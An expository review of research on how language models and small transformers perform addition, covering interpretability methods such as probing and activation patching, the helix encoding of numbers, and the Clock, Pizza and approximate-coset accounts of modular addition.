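# Can Language Models' Mathematical Abilities Be Explained by Their Internal Representations, and What Would Make the Explanation Complete?

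## What a representation-level explanation is and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many language models can add, although no programmer wrote an addition routine into them. They learned to add during training, which adjusted billions of numerical weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and still not know what procedure the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. Addition is one of its standard test cases because the correct answers are undisputed and people already know several ways to compute them.

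In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (February 2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark presented what they called the "first representation-level explanation" of a language model's mathematical capability. They studied how the mid-sized models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They concluded that the models encode numbers along a generalized helix (a straight line combined with several circles) and add by rotating this helix.

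A representation-level explanation of how a model adds 36 and 59 must describe both how the model encodes the two numbers and how its components turn those encodings into 95. Older research on circuits and features differs from this. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. For 36+59, it might be a list of thirty components that together suffice to produce 95. This list identifies where the computation happens, but not what information the components pass to one another. Research on features looks for the quantities a network encodes. It might show that the last digit, 6, can be read from the network's internal state at "36", without showing how that 6 combines with the 9 of 59. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit earlier teams with a circuit for addition in language models, with evidence that periodic number features matter for it, and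 with a full mechanism for tiny networks that only do addition. Their claim to be "first" therefore rests on combining these pieces in a general-purpose model.

### One sum through the network

A model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. GPT-J has a single token for every number up to 361, Pythia up to 557 and Llama 3.1 up to 999, while Gemma 2 splits every number into digits. So "95" is one token for the first three and two for Gemma 2. The scheme can also change within a model family. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists early Llama versions among the models that give each digit its own token.

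This matters because a model produces one token per forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Llama 3.1 must compute all of 95 in one pass, while Gemma 2 needs only the 9 at first, although that 9 depends on the carry from 6+9. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) separated the effects of input and output tokenization by training small models on three-digit sums with one scheme for the question and another for the answer. Models with the same output scheme behaved alike, regardless of the input scheme. When a model wrote its answer digit by digit, units first, its state at the "=" sign contained only the units digit. When it wrote the answer as one token, that state contained all three digits by the last layer. How a model adds therefore depends partly on how much of the answer it must produce at once.

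All these models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, 4,096 numbers long in GPT-J, and each layer adds its output to that vector:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here *h* is the vector for token *i* after layer *l*, *a* is the contribution of the attention heads, and *m* is the contribution of the MLP, the layer's feed-forward part. An attention head copies information from one token position to another. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. GPT-J has 28 layers, each with 16 heads and 16,384 neurons. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most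 likely next token.

GPT-J reads "36+59=" as four tokens and must predict the answer at the last one, "=". According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the encodings of 36 and 59 to that position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn these into an encoding of 95. Finally, the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that encoding into a high logit for the token "95".

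Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a broadly similar division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. They used early decoding, which applies the model's final conversion into tokens to the residual stream at intermediate layers. For sums the size of 36+59, the correct answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the stable top prediction around layers 32 to 34. The numbers to be added appeared among the top predictions after attention modules but never after MLPs. In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers was ever the top prediction. Since addition requires both, the other must be present in a form that early decoding does not turn into a recognisable token, which is a good reason to want a theory of the encoding itself.

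### What counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" loosely. Yetman (2025) complains in *Representation in large language models* that the word has come to cover nearly any internal state between input and output. Harding (2023) proposed three stricter criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) paraphrase and adopt them in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

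When a model computes 36 + 59, the pattern of activations at the token "36" represents that number if it meets three criteria. First, the pattern must carry information about the number, correlating with it well enough for someone to recover 36. Second, the model must use that information, so removing it should make the model worse at the sum. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent the input. If an experimenter replaces it with the pattern that normally goes with 37, the model should answer 96 instead of 95.

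The two versions of the third criterion differ slightly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi introduce an error and check whether the model makes the predicted mistake. Harding starts from a mistake the model has already made and moves the encoding towards the true value. If the output improves, the encoding caused the mistake. Her version is more useful for explaining wrong sums.

Yetman rejects the criterion entirely. His own definition requires information that the system can exploit, that enables robust behaviour and that plays a causal part in that behaviour. He argues that the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails. For example, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works perfectly well for a driver who stays on the highways. This is a fair objection to treating misrepresentation as a complete theory of error, but the criterion is still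 useful in arithmetic because experimenters can predict the specific wrong answer that an incorrect encoding should produce.

### Three levels of explanation

In *Vision* (1982), the computational neuroscientist Marr described three levels at which to understand a machine that processes information, using a cash register as an example. The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is how the register represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them, which for most registers means decimal digits and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the procedure. A child adding with pencil and paper may follow the same procedure as the register, even though the two are physically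 different.

Notation and procedure depend on each other. Column addition suits decimal digits. To add 36 and 59, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. A machine that encodes numbers as angles could turn a dial through 36 hundredths of a circle, then another 59, to reach 95. At the top level both methods perform the same computation, so we can't tell which one was used from correct answers alone. We can sometimes tell from mistakes, because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under difficult conditions.

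A representation-level explanation aims at the middle level. Researchers disagree about where the study of single heads and neurons belongs. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place circuits and the techniques for finding them at the bottom level, by analogy with neuroscience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, and say there is little left to learn about these. The disagreement is largely about labels, and on either view a list of important neurons does not yet specify an algorithm.

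### Probing and intervening

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from activations. For example, a researcher might train one on the state at "=" to predict the last digit of the sum, then check that it outputs 5 for 36+59 when that sum was not in its training set. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it, so probing tests only Harding's first criterion. Failure is even weaker evidence, because a probe that can draw only straight boundaries may miss a quantity that lies on a circle.

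Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing that component's contribution. The researcher sets one attention head's output to zero, or to its average over many sums, and checks whether the model still answers 95. If the answer changes, the head contributed something, but perhaps only the information that the text is a sum. Zeroing can also push the network into a state that no real input produces. Ablation may understate a head's contribution, because backup components can take over when others are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss.

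Activation patching is more selective. The researcher saves the state at "36" during a run on 36+59, then runs 21+59 and overwrites the state at "21" with the saved one. If the logit for 95 rises, the saved state carries whatever distinguishes 36 from 21. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this rise, averaged over 100 pairs of sums. The method cannot detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues exchanged attention outputs between 78+62 and 78+93 to trace the second number, and between 78+62 and 78−62 to trace the operator.

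Patching states from the intact run into the altered one shows which states are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can disagree. If a sum needs one head to deliver the tens and another to deliver the units, restoring either head alone does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one spoils it. If two heads deliver the same information, restoring either one recovers the answer, and corrupting only one leaves it intact. Both tests cover only the range of prompts used.

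An interchange intervention is physically the same operation, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note. What changes is that the researcher first writes down an algorithm and derives from it what each swap should do. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds by columns and stores the carry somewhere. The sum 36+59 has a carry of 1, and 32+54 has none. Moving the second sum's carry into the first should make the model answer 85, which is the correct answer to neither. If 85 appears, the hypothesis has passed a test that a vague claim about "important components" could not even sit. In Geiger and colleagues' notation the requirement is

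$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where *L* is the network, *H* the proposed algorithm, *i* an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation from network states into the algorithm's quantities. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as intervening on the algorithm directly.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, applied the method to Gemma 4 12B, a model that writes numbers digit by digit. They searched its residual stream, near the end of the network, for 22 directions that control the result, and swapped only those:

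$$h_b' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b)$$

The base sum's state is *h_b*, the donor sum's is *h_d*, and *R* holds the 22 directions; the rest of the 3,840-dimensional vector stays the same. If the model is working on 36+59 and receives the coordinates from 17+35, it should write 52. Across addition and subtraction, in text and in images, the model wrote the donor's complete answer in 69% to 86% of swaps. Some of the directions controlled a digit the model had not yet written. When two results shared their first digit, as 95 and 92 do, swapping these directions left the 9 unchanged and changed the next digit to the donor's in 77.6% of cases. Gemma 4 evidently prepares more of the answer in advance than Baeumel and colleagues' small digit-by-digit models did. However, the team chose the directions because swapping them worked, and did so at a point where most of the computation is over,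 so the result shows where the answer is represented but not how the model computed it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates that a swap in selected directions can also succeed without changing the representation the model normally uses.

### Four questions for any explanation

Accounts of arithmetic in language models differ in method and in ambition, and four questions make them comparable.

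1. Which behaviour does the explanation cover? Kantamneni and Tegmark tested 10,000 sums, all with single-token answers. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. The patching experiments used only sums that the model could solve, which puts about a fifth of GPT-J's answers outside them.

2. Does the model use the representation? The answer has to come from interventions, and separately for each model. In Llama 3.1-8B the directions that best match periodic encodings of number recover 84% of the effect of a full swap, according to Juan and colleagues. In Gemma 4 12B they recover 23%.

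3. Does anyone know the step from the inputs to the answer? Kantamneni and Tegmark present evidence that encodings of 36 and 59 go into certain MLPs and an encoding of 95 comes out. They suspect that the model relies on an identity such as cos(*a*+*b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not isolate that computation and write that they do not know the exact mechanism.

4. How much of the behaviour is left over? Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. A pocket calculator agrees with Llama 3.1 on 98% of these sums and explains nothing about it. The remaining 2% count as well, since a faithful explanation has to reproduce the model's wrong answers along with its right ones.

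## Modular addition in small transformers

Much of what researchers know about how a network can add comes from networks far smaller than GPT-J. They train a transformer, often with a single layer, to do modular addition and nothing else. Modular addition wraps around. Modulo 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58 and any larger sum loses 59, so 40+30 makes 70−59, or 11. The network receives *a* and *b* and must output

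$$c = (a+b) \bmod n$$

With *n* = 59 there are only 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can check any claim about the network on all of them. Each number is a single token, there are no carries, and the network is small enough to inspect in full. Since 2023 researchers have explained nearly the same networks in several different ways, even though a complete explanation of learned arithmetic should be easiest to find here.

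### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It had a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned by the end of it.

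They started with the embedding matrix, the table of vectors that the network learns for its 113 numbers. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. Training could have given the numbers almost any vectors. In fact nearly the whole table consisted of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency *k*, counting once through all *n* numbers goes *k* times round a circle, and the number *a* becomes the point

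$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their two angles. Call these *A* and *B*. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds them with the identities

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

and then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

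where the α's are fixed positive weights. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication. Later researchers call it the Clock algorithm, because people add hours on a clock face in the same way.

To add 40 and 30 modulo 59 at frequency 1, we represent 40 as an angle of 244.1° and 30 as 183.1°. The angles add up to 427.1°, or 67.1° after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle for 11, so 11 scores cos 0, or 1. The next number, 12, is 1/59 of a turn away and scores 0.994. The correct answer scores highest, but the margin is so slim that a small error anywhere in the network could reverse the order.

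Frequency 27 separates 11 from 12. It places neighbouring numbers 27/59 of a turn apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle, so 11 again scores 1 while 12 scores −0.965. The table sums the scores with equal weights and includes a third frequency, 17.

| Frequencies | Score of 11 | Score of 12 | Best wrong answers | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 10 and 12 | 0.994 |
| 1 and 27 | 2 | 0.030 | 9 and 13 | 1.839 |
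| 1, 27 and 17 | 3 | −0.208 | 4 and 18 | 2.018 |

Each frequency scores different wrong answers almost as high as the correct one, 11. Adding frequency 27 nearly eliminates 12, but two steps at that frequency make almost a full turn, so 13 still scores close to 11 until frequency 17 is added. The margin between 11 and the best wrong answer grows from 0.006 to 0.16 with frequency 27, and then to 0.98 with frequency 17.

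### How well the Clock account was tested

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by working backwards from the output. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along those directions, cos *w*(*a*+*b*) and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neuron activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all possible questions and answers.

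The ablation results also fit this explanation. The loss, the penalty that training minimises, is low when a network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues erased the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

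This is strong evidence about how the network encodes numbers and scores answers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same encoding and scoring in networks trained modulo 31 under two different learning rules. The sum of cosines, fitted only to the training pairs, classified every unseen pair correctly in all five runs of each rule.

The evidence about the middle step is weaker. The identities require products such as cos *A* cos *B*, which a network cannot compute just by weighting and adding its inputs, so this step must be nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues attributed it to "the attention and MLP layers" together. They found that two of the four attention heads roughly computed such products, while the other two only enlarged the embeddings. But most of their ablations replace or remove the *result* of the multiplication, so any mechanism that delivered the same waves to the output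 would have passed these tests.

### Averaging instead of adding angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found what looked like another mechanism. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input. The other had constant attention, so each head copied equally from both numbers. Constant attention can add two vectors but cannot multiply them. The constant-attention networks still solved the task, and their embeddings formed circles like those in the ordinary networks.

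Zhong and colleagues proposed that these networks average the two points on the circle. The average is the midpoint between them:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For 40 and 30 at frequency 1, the midpoint lies at 213.6°, at a distance of 0.86 from the centre. The numbers 5 and 6 also sum to 11, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side, at 33.6°. Every pair that sums to 11 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. The region closest to the line forms two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name Pizza.

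The MLP still has to treat the two ends of the line alike, and absolute values do that. Its neurons are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, so two ReLUs with opposite signs add up to an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues then use the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

With *t* equal to half the summed angle, this gives back the cosine of the whole angle. Shifting *t* gives the sine in the same way. Real networks use more terms than this two-term version, and Yip and colleagues later described the MLP's work as numerical integration. The resulting score is

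$$\text{logit}_{\text{Pizza}}(c) \approx \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The Pizza's score differs from the Clock's only by the factor in front, which is the length of the averaged vector and can be close to zero. The sum 20+50 also makes 11, but at frequency 1 the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre and every candidate answer scores close to zero. At frequency 27, the same pair's midpoint is 0.66 from the centre. A Pizza therefore needs several frequencies to get such pairs right reliably, while a Clock needs them only for a comfortable margin.

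To tell the two algorithms apart automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics. *Gradient symmetricity* asks whether a small change to the embedding of *a* affects a logit *Q* in the same way as the same change to the embedding of *b*:

$$s_g = \text{average over } (a,b,c) \text{ of } \ \frac{g\cdot h}{|g|\,|h|}$$

where *g* is the gradient of *Q* with respect to the first embedding and *h* the gradient with respect to the second. The fraction is 1 when the two point the same way. A network that only uses the average of the embeddings must score 1. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the score falls. *Distance irrelevance* concerns the logit *L* of the correct answer:

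$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \ \text{std}(L_{a,b} \mid b-a=d)}{\text{std}(L_{a,b})}$$

Distance irrelevance is low when the network's confidence depends largely on the distance between the two numbers, as the extra factor in the Pizza score implies. The example network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while the one with ordinary attention had 33.36% and 0.85.

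A more direct comparison also favoured the Pizza formula in the constant-attention network. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of its embeddings at a time and compared all its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained networks that mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks' scores changed fairly abruptly from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks changed at a higher share. A few networks seemed to be hybrids.

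Researchers had hoped that similar networks trained on similar data would learn similar mechanisms, which they call the universality hypothesis. Here a small change in architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm for the same 3,481 addition problems. If that is common, we might learn little about one language model from an explanation of another. The Clock still became the better known of the two algorithms, and Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed a version of it for GPT-J, Pythia and Llama.

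The metrics do not fully identify the algorithm a network uses. Symmetric gradients rule out a Clock, which is how Zhong and colleagues use the measure, but asymmetric gradients show only that a network does something besides averaging. They define the Pizza by the pattern in its scores, without specifying its internal circuit, because they proved that the extra factor appears in any symmetric linear combination of the input waves. The comparison also leaves out the many networks without circular embeddings. By their criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

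### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They trained transformers with both kinds of attention and also plain MLPs, with one to four layers each, and looked at the input to each first-layer neuron before the ReLU. In nearly every case a very simple formula fitted:

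$$N(a,b) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{n}+\phi^L\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{n}+\phi^R\right)$$

This "simple neuron" has one wave in *a* and one in *b*, both with frequency *f*, and no product of the two. The phases φ^L and φ^R set where the waves peak.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, contrasts this result with that of Nanda and colleagues, whose neuron formulas contained products. But the two fits can both be right about the same neuron, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' output, after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the input. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves can create products of waves. The simple neurons do count against the idea that attention has already multiplied the two numbers before the MLP begins.

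The proposed common algorithm is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose someone wants a number from 0 to 90 and knows only that it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number qualifies, in this case 10, because 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1 and their product is 91. The numbers that leave a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a set called a coset, and the answer is the one number the two cosets share.

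This cannot work modulo 59 or 113, since both are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore used a looser notion, the *approximate coset*, which is a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. Modulo 59, the numbers closest to 11 at frequency 1 are 9, 10, 12 and 13. At frequency 27, each step along the circle adds or subtracts 24, so the closest are 0, 22, 35 and 46. The two sets share only 11. They proved that simple neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers activate on linear combinations of them. In its most general form, the algorithm uses a few frequencies, each with a group of neurons that pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up the results.

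"A few" turns out to mean a number that grows like the logarithm of *n*. The correct answer collects a score of 1 from every frequency. For a wrong answer, a randomly chosen frequency contributes the cosine of what is in effect a random angle, which is only occasionally close to 1. To rival the correct answer, a wrong one has to be lucky at almost every frequency, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the number of frequencies rises. The number of wrong answers only grows in proportion to *n*. A logarithmic number of frequencies is therefore enough to keep all of them down at once. In the theorem that McCracken and colleagues proved, *m* random frequencies suffice if

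$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With probability at least ρ, the correct answer then scores higher than every wrong one by more than δ*m*. For a probability of 90% and δ = 0.1, the formula gives five frequencies when the modulus *n* is 59 and nine when it is a hundred times larger.

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks with many different moduli, both prime and composite, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. They could not explain one exception, a one-layer MLP without learned embeddings, which uses every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding either learned embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful. They also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs.

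The results on the number of frequencies and the form of the first-layer neurons are real gains, and they hold across far more networks than earlier work examined. The resemblance to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser. In that theorem, each remainder excludes every number outside its coset, whereas a cosine only makes some numbers score higher than others. The comparison has some support where exact cosets exist, because networks trained modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that fit the factors of 66. But the score in the theorem about frequencies is the same sum of cosines that Nanda and colleagues had already found. The general algorithm also does not specify how a network gets from *a* and *b* to their sum, which is the step where Clock and Pizza differ.

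### Discs where the Clock predicts circles

Largely the same team examined that step in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They grouped all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and recorded their inputs for all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. Each pair becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If attention has already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point, and the points should form a circle. If attention has only averaged the embeddings, each point is the midpoint of two embeddings, and the points should fill a disc.

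They proved a theorem about which shapes are possible. It concerns networks that use one learned embedding table for both numbers, and it makes these assumptions:

- Every neuron in the group is a simple neuron, and all share one frequency.
- The group has at least two neurons.
- The phases φ^L and φ^R follow the same probability distribution. The reason for expecting this is that *a*+*b* equals *b*+*a*.
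- The joint distribution of the phases has a support of positive measure. The proof uses this to rule out phases confined to a few isolated values.

Under these assumptions there are, with probability 1, two possibilities. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, the points lie on a disc with the coordinates

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{n}$$

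Otherwise they lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs the four coordinates cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. The disc is a flattened version of the torus. To see where it comes from, expand a simple neuron with equal phases:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi) = (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

Each neuron has its own φ, but all of them combine the same two quantities, which are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint up to a factor of two.

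Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly remark that the Clock's circle cannot occur under these assumptions. The assumption of simple neurons nearly guarantees this, because a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* can never equal cos(θ_a+θ_b). The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether trained networks meet the assumptions, which only measurement can determine.

For this, they downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In both networks, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in the group they examined, and the points formed a disc. The disc shape is what distinguishes between the accounts, since a circle would also need just two directions. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side produced the torus,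 with four directions that each explained about 25% of the variance.

Two networks are a small sample, so the team also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and found the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated each neuron most. When a neuron's phases are equal, that pair has *a* = *b*. In both kinds of transformer, the pairs clustered around *a* = *b* with a modest spread. The distance between the two transformers' distributions was 0.03, while the side-by-side MLP's distribution was 0.17 to 0.20 from either. The team also counted the holes in the shapes in 100 networks of each architecture and depth, and the two kinds of transformer were again similar. The first layer of both mostly gave discs, which have no hole, and circles appeared in later layers. The team concluded that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues had defined it is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

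This convincingly describes most of what happens in the first layer. "The same algorithm" is a stronger claim, and results in the team's own appendix qualify it. Some first-layer neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also contain a wave in *a*+*b*, so attention there performs a little of the multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this a "weak non-linearity". They also recomputed gradient symmetricity for all 205,379 combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. The two kinds of transformer overlapped, and neither of the old metrics always distinguished them. But their distributions differed by 0.78, which the team rates as a very strong difference, on a scale where constant attention and the side-by-side MLP differed by 1.35. The disc is also an approximation, because the phases in trained transformers are only nearly equal, and the theorem, applied strictly, assigns any group with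 unequal phases to the torus.

### One algorithm or several

Computer scientists have long doubted that there is a fact about whether two programs run the same algorithm, yet both sides of this dispute talk as if there were one for two networks. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers divides and keeps the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. These look like different algorithms, but the difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky writes that one can count every program as its own algorithm, or count all programs that compute the same function as one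 algorithm. He considers any choice between these extremes subjective.

The number of algorithms that modular-addition networks learn depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Every successful network computes the same function, so at the coarsest level there is just one. There is still only one if an algorithm means a small set of frequencies whose cosines add up to a peak at the right answer. The input to the first MLP layer has nearly the same shape in the two kinds of transformer, but a different shape in the side-by-side MLP. The transformers differ in degree in how symmetric their gradients are. The individual weights are different in every training run.

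Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the networks at a fairly coarse level, hypothesizing that they all approximate a single map. This map takes a point on the torus, given by the cosines and sines of the two angles, to the point on a circle that marks the angles' sum. It is the pair of identities that Nanda and colleagues started from. In their workshop abstract, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and say that both kinds of transformer contain both motifs, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. The Clock therefore still describes what the whole network computes. The version that failed is the more specific claim that attention adds the angles before the MLP does anything. Nanda and colleagues never quite claimed this, since they divided the computation between attention and the MLP.

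Sameness of mechanism could also be a matter of degree. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) score how alike two networks are without first working out what either one does. They make variants of each network that should preserve its mechanism, then check whether the two families' internal representations are harder to tell apart than would be expected by chance if the mechanisms differed. They tested this on hand-coded transformers that recognise permutations, four that sort the list in different ways and two that count. Different sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 against each other, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting. They also found that they could not define sameness sensibly without first choosing a level of abstraction.

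The right level depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to know how many frequencies a network will need at a larger modulus can ignore the difference between Clock and Pizza, but predicting which sums a network is least confident about requires the factor that depends on *a*−*b*. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* reports one practical test of the torus-to-circle account, which correctly predicted the Fourier features that would be targeted by the most efficient adversarial perturbations (small changes made to cause errors).

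Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered their networks, and their evidence about the embeddings and the logits still stands. Other researchers changed the account of the step between them, which the original ablations constrained least, by altering the attention mechanism and measuring the neurons before the ReLU. When an explanation has several steps, passing a test of the output gives little assurance about a step that could have been different without changing the test's result.

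Later work mostly builds on the older account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still presents the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that grokked networks learn. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock to modular multiplication, which becomes addition when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, and Wu and colleagues have worked on verified explanations for other group operations. But three years after the first answer, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) opens with the question of how exactly a trained network uses its Fourier features to add.

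## The helix account of addition in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which learned addition from general text, all add with a form of the Clock algorithm. The algorithm's circles suit modular addition, where numbers wrap around, but ordinary sums don't wrap around. Of the 10,000 test sums, GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%, and all three made more mistakes when the numbers were large. The models did noticeably worse on a bare "36+59=", so each sum followed a short instruction such as "Output ONLY a number." Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

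### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how GPT-J encodes a number before it adds anything. They ran the model on the whole numbers up to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these vectors showed strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so part of the encoding repeats. Another part changes almost linearly with the number, and for the numbers 0 to 99 this is the direction along which the vectors vary most. This linear pattern breaks at 100, which suggests that GPT-J encodes three-digit numbers differently.

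They combined the two parts in a formula for the residual stream *h* at the token for a number *a*:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

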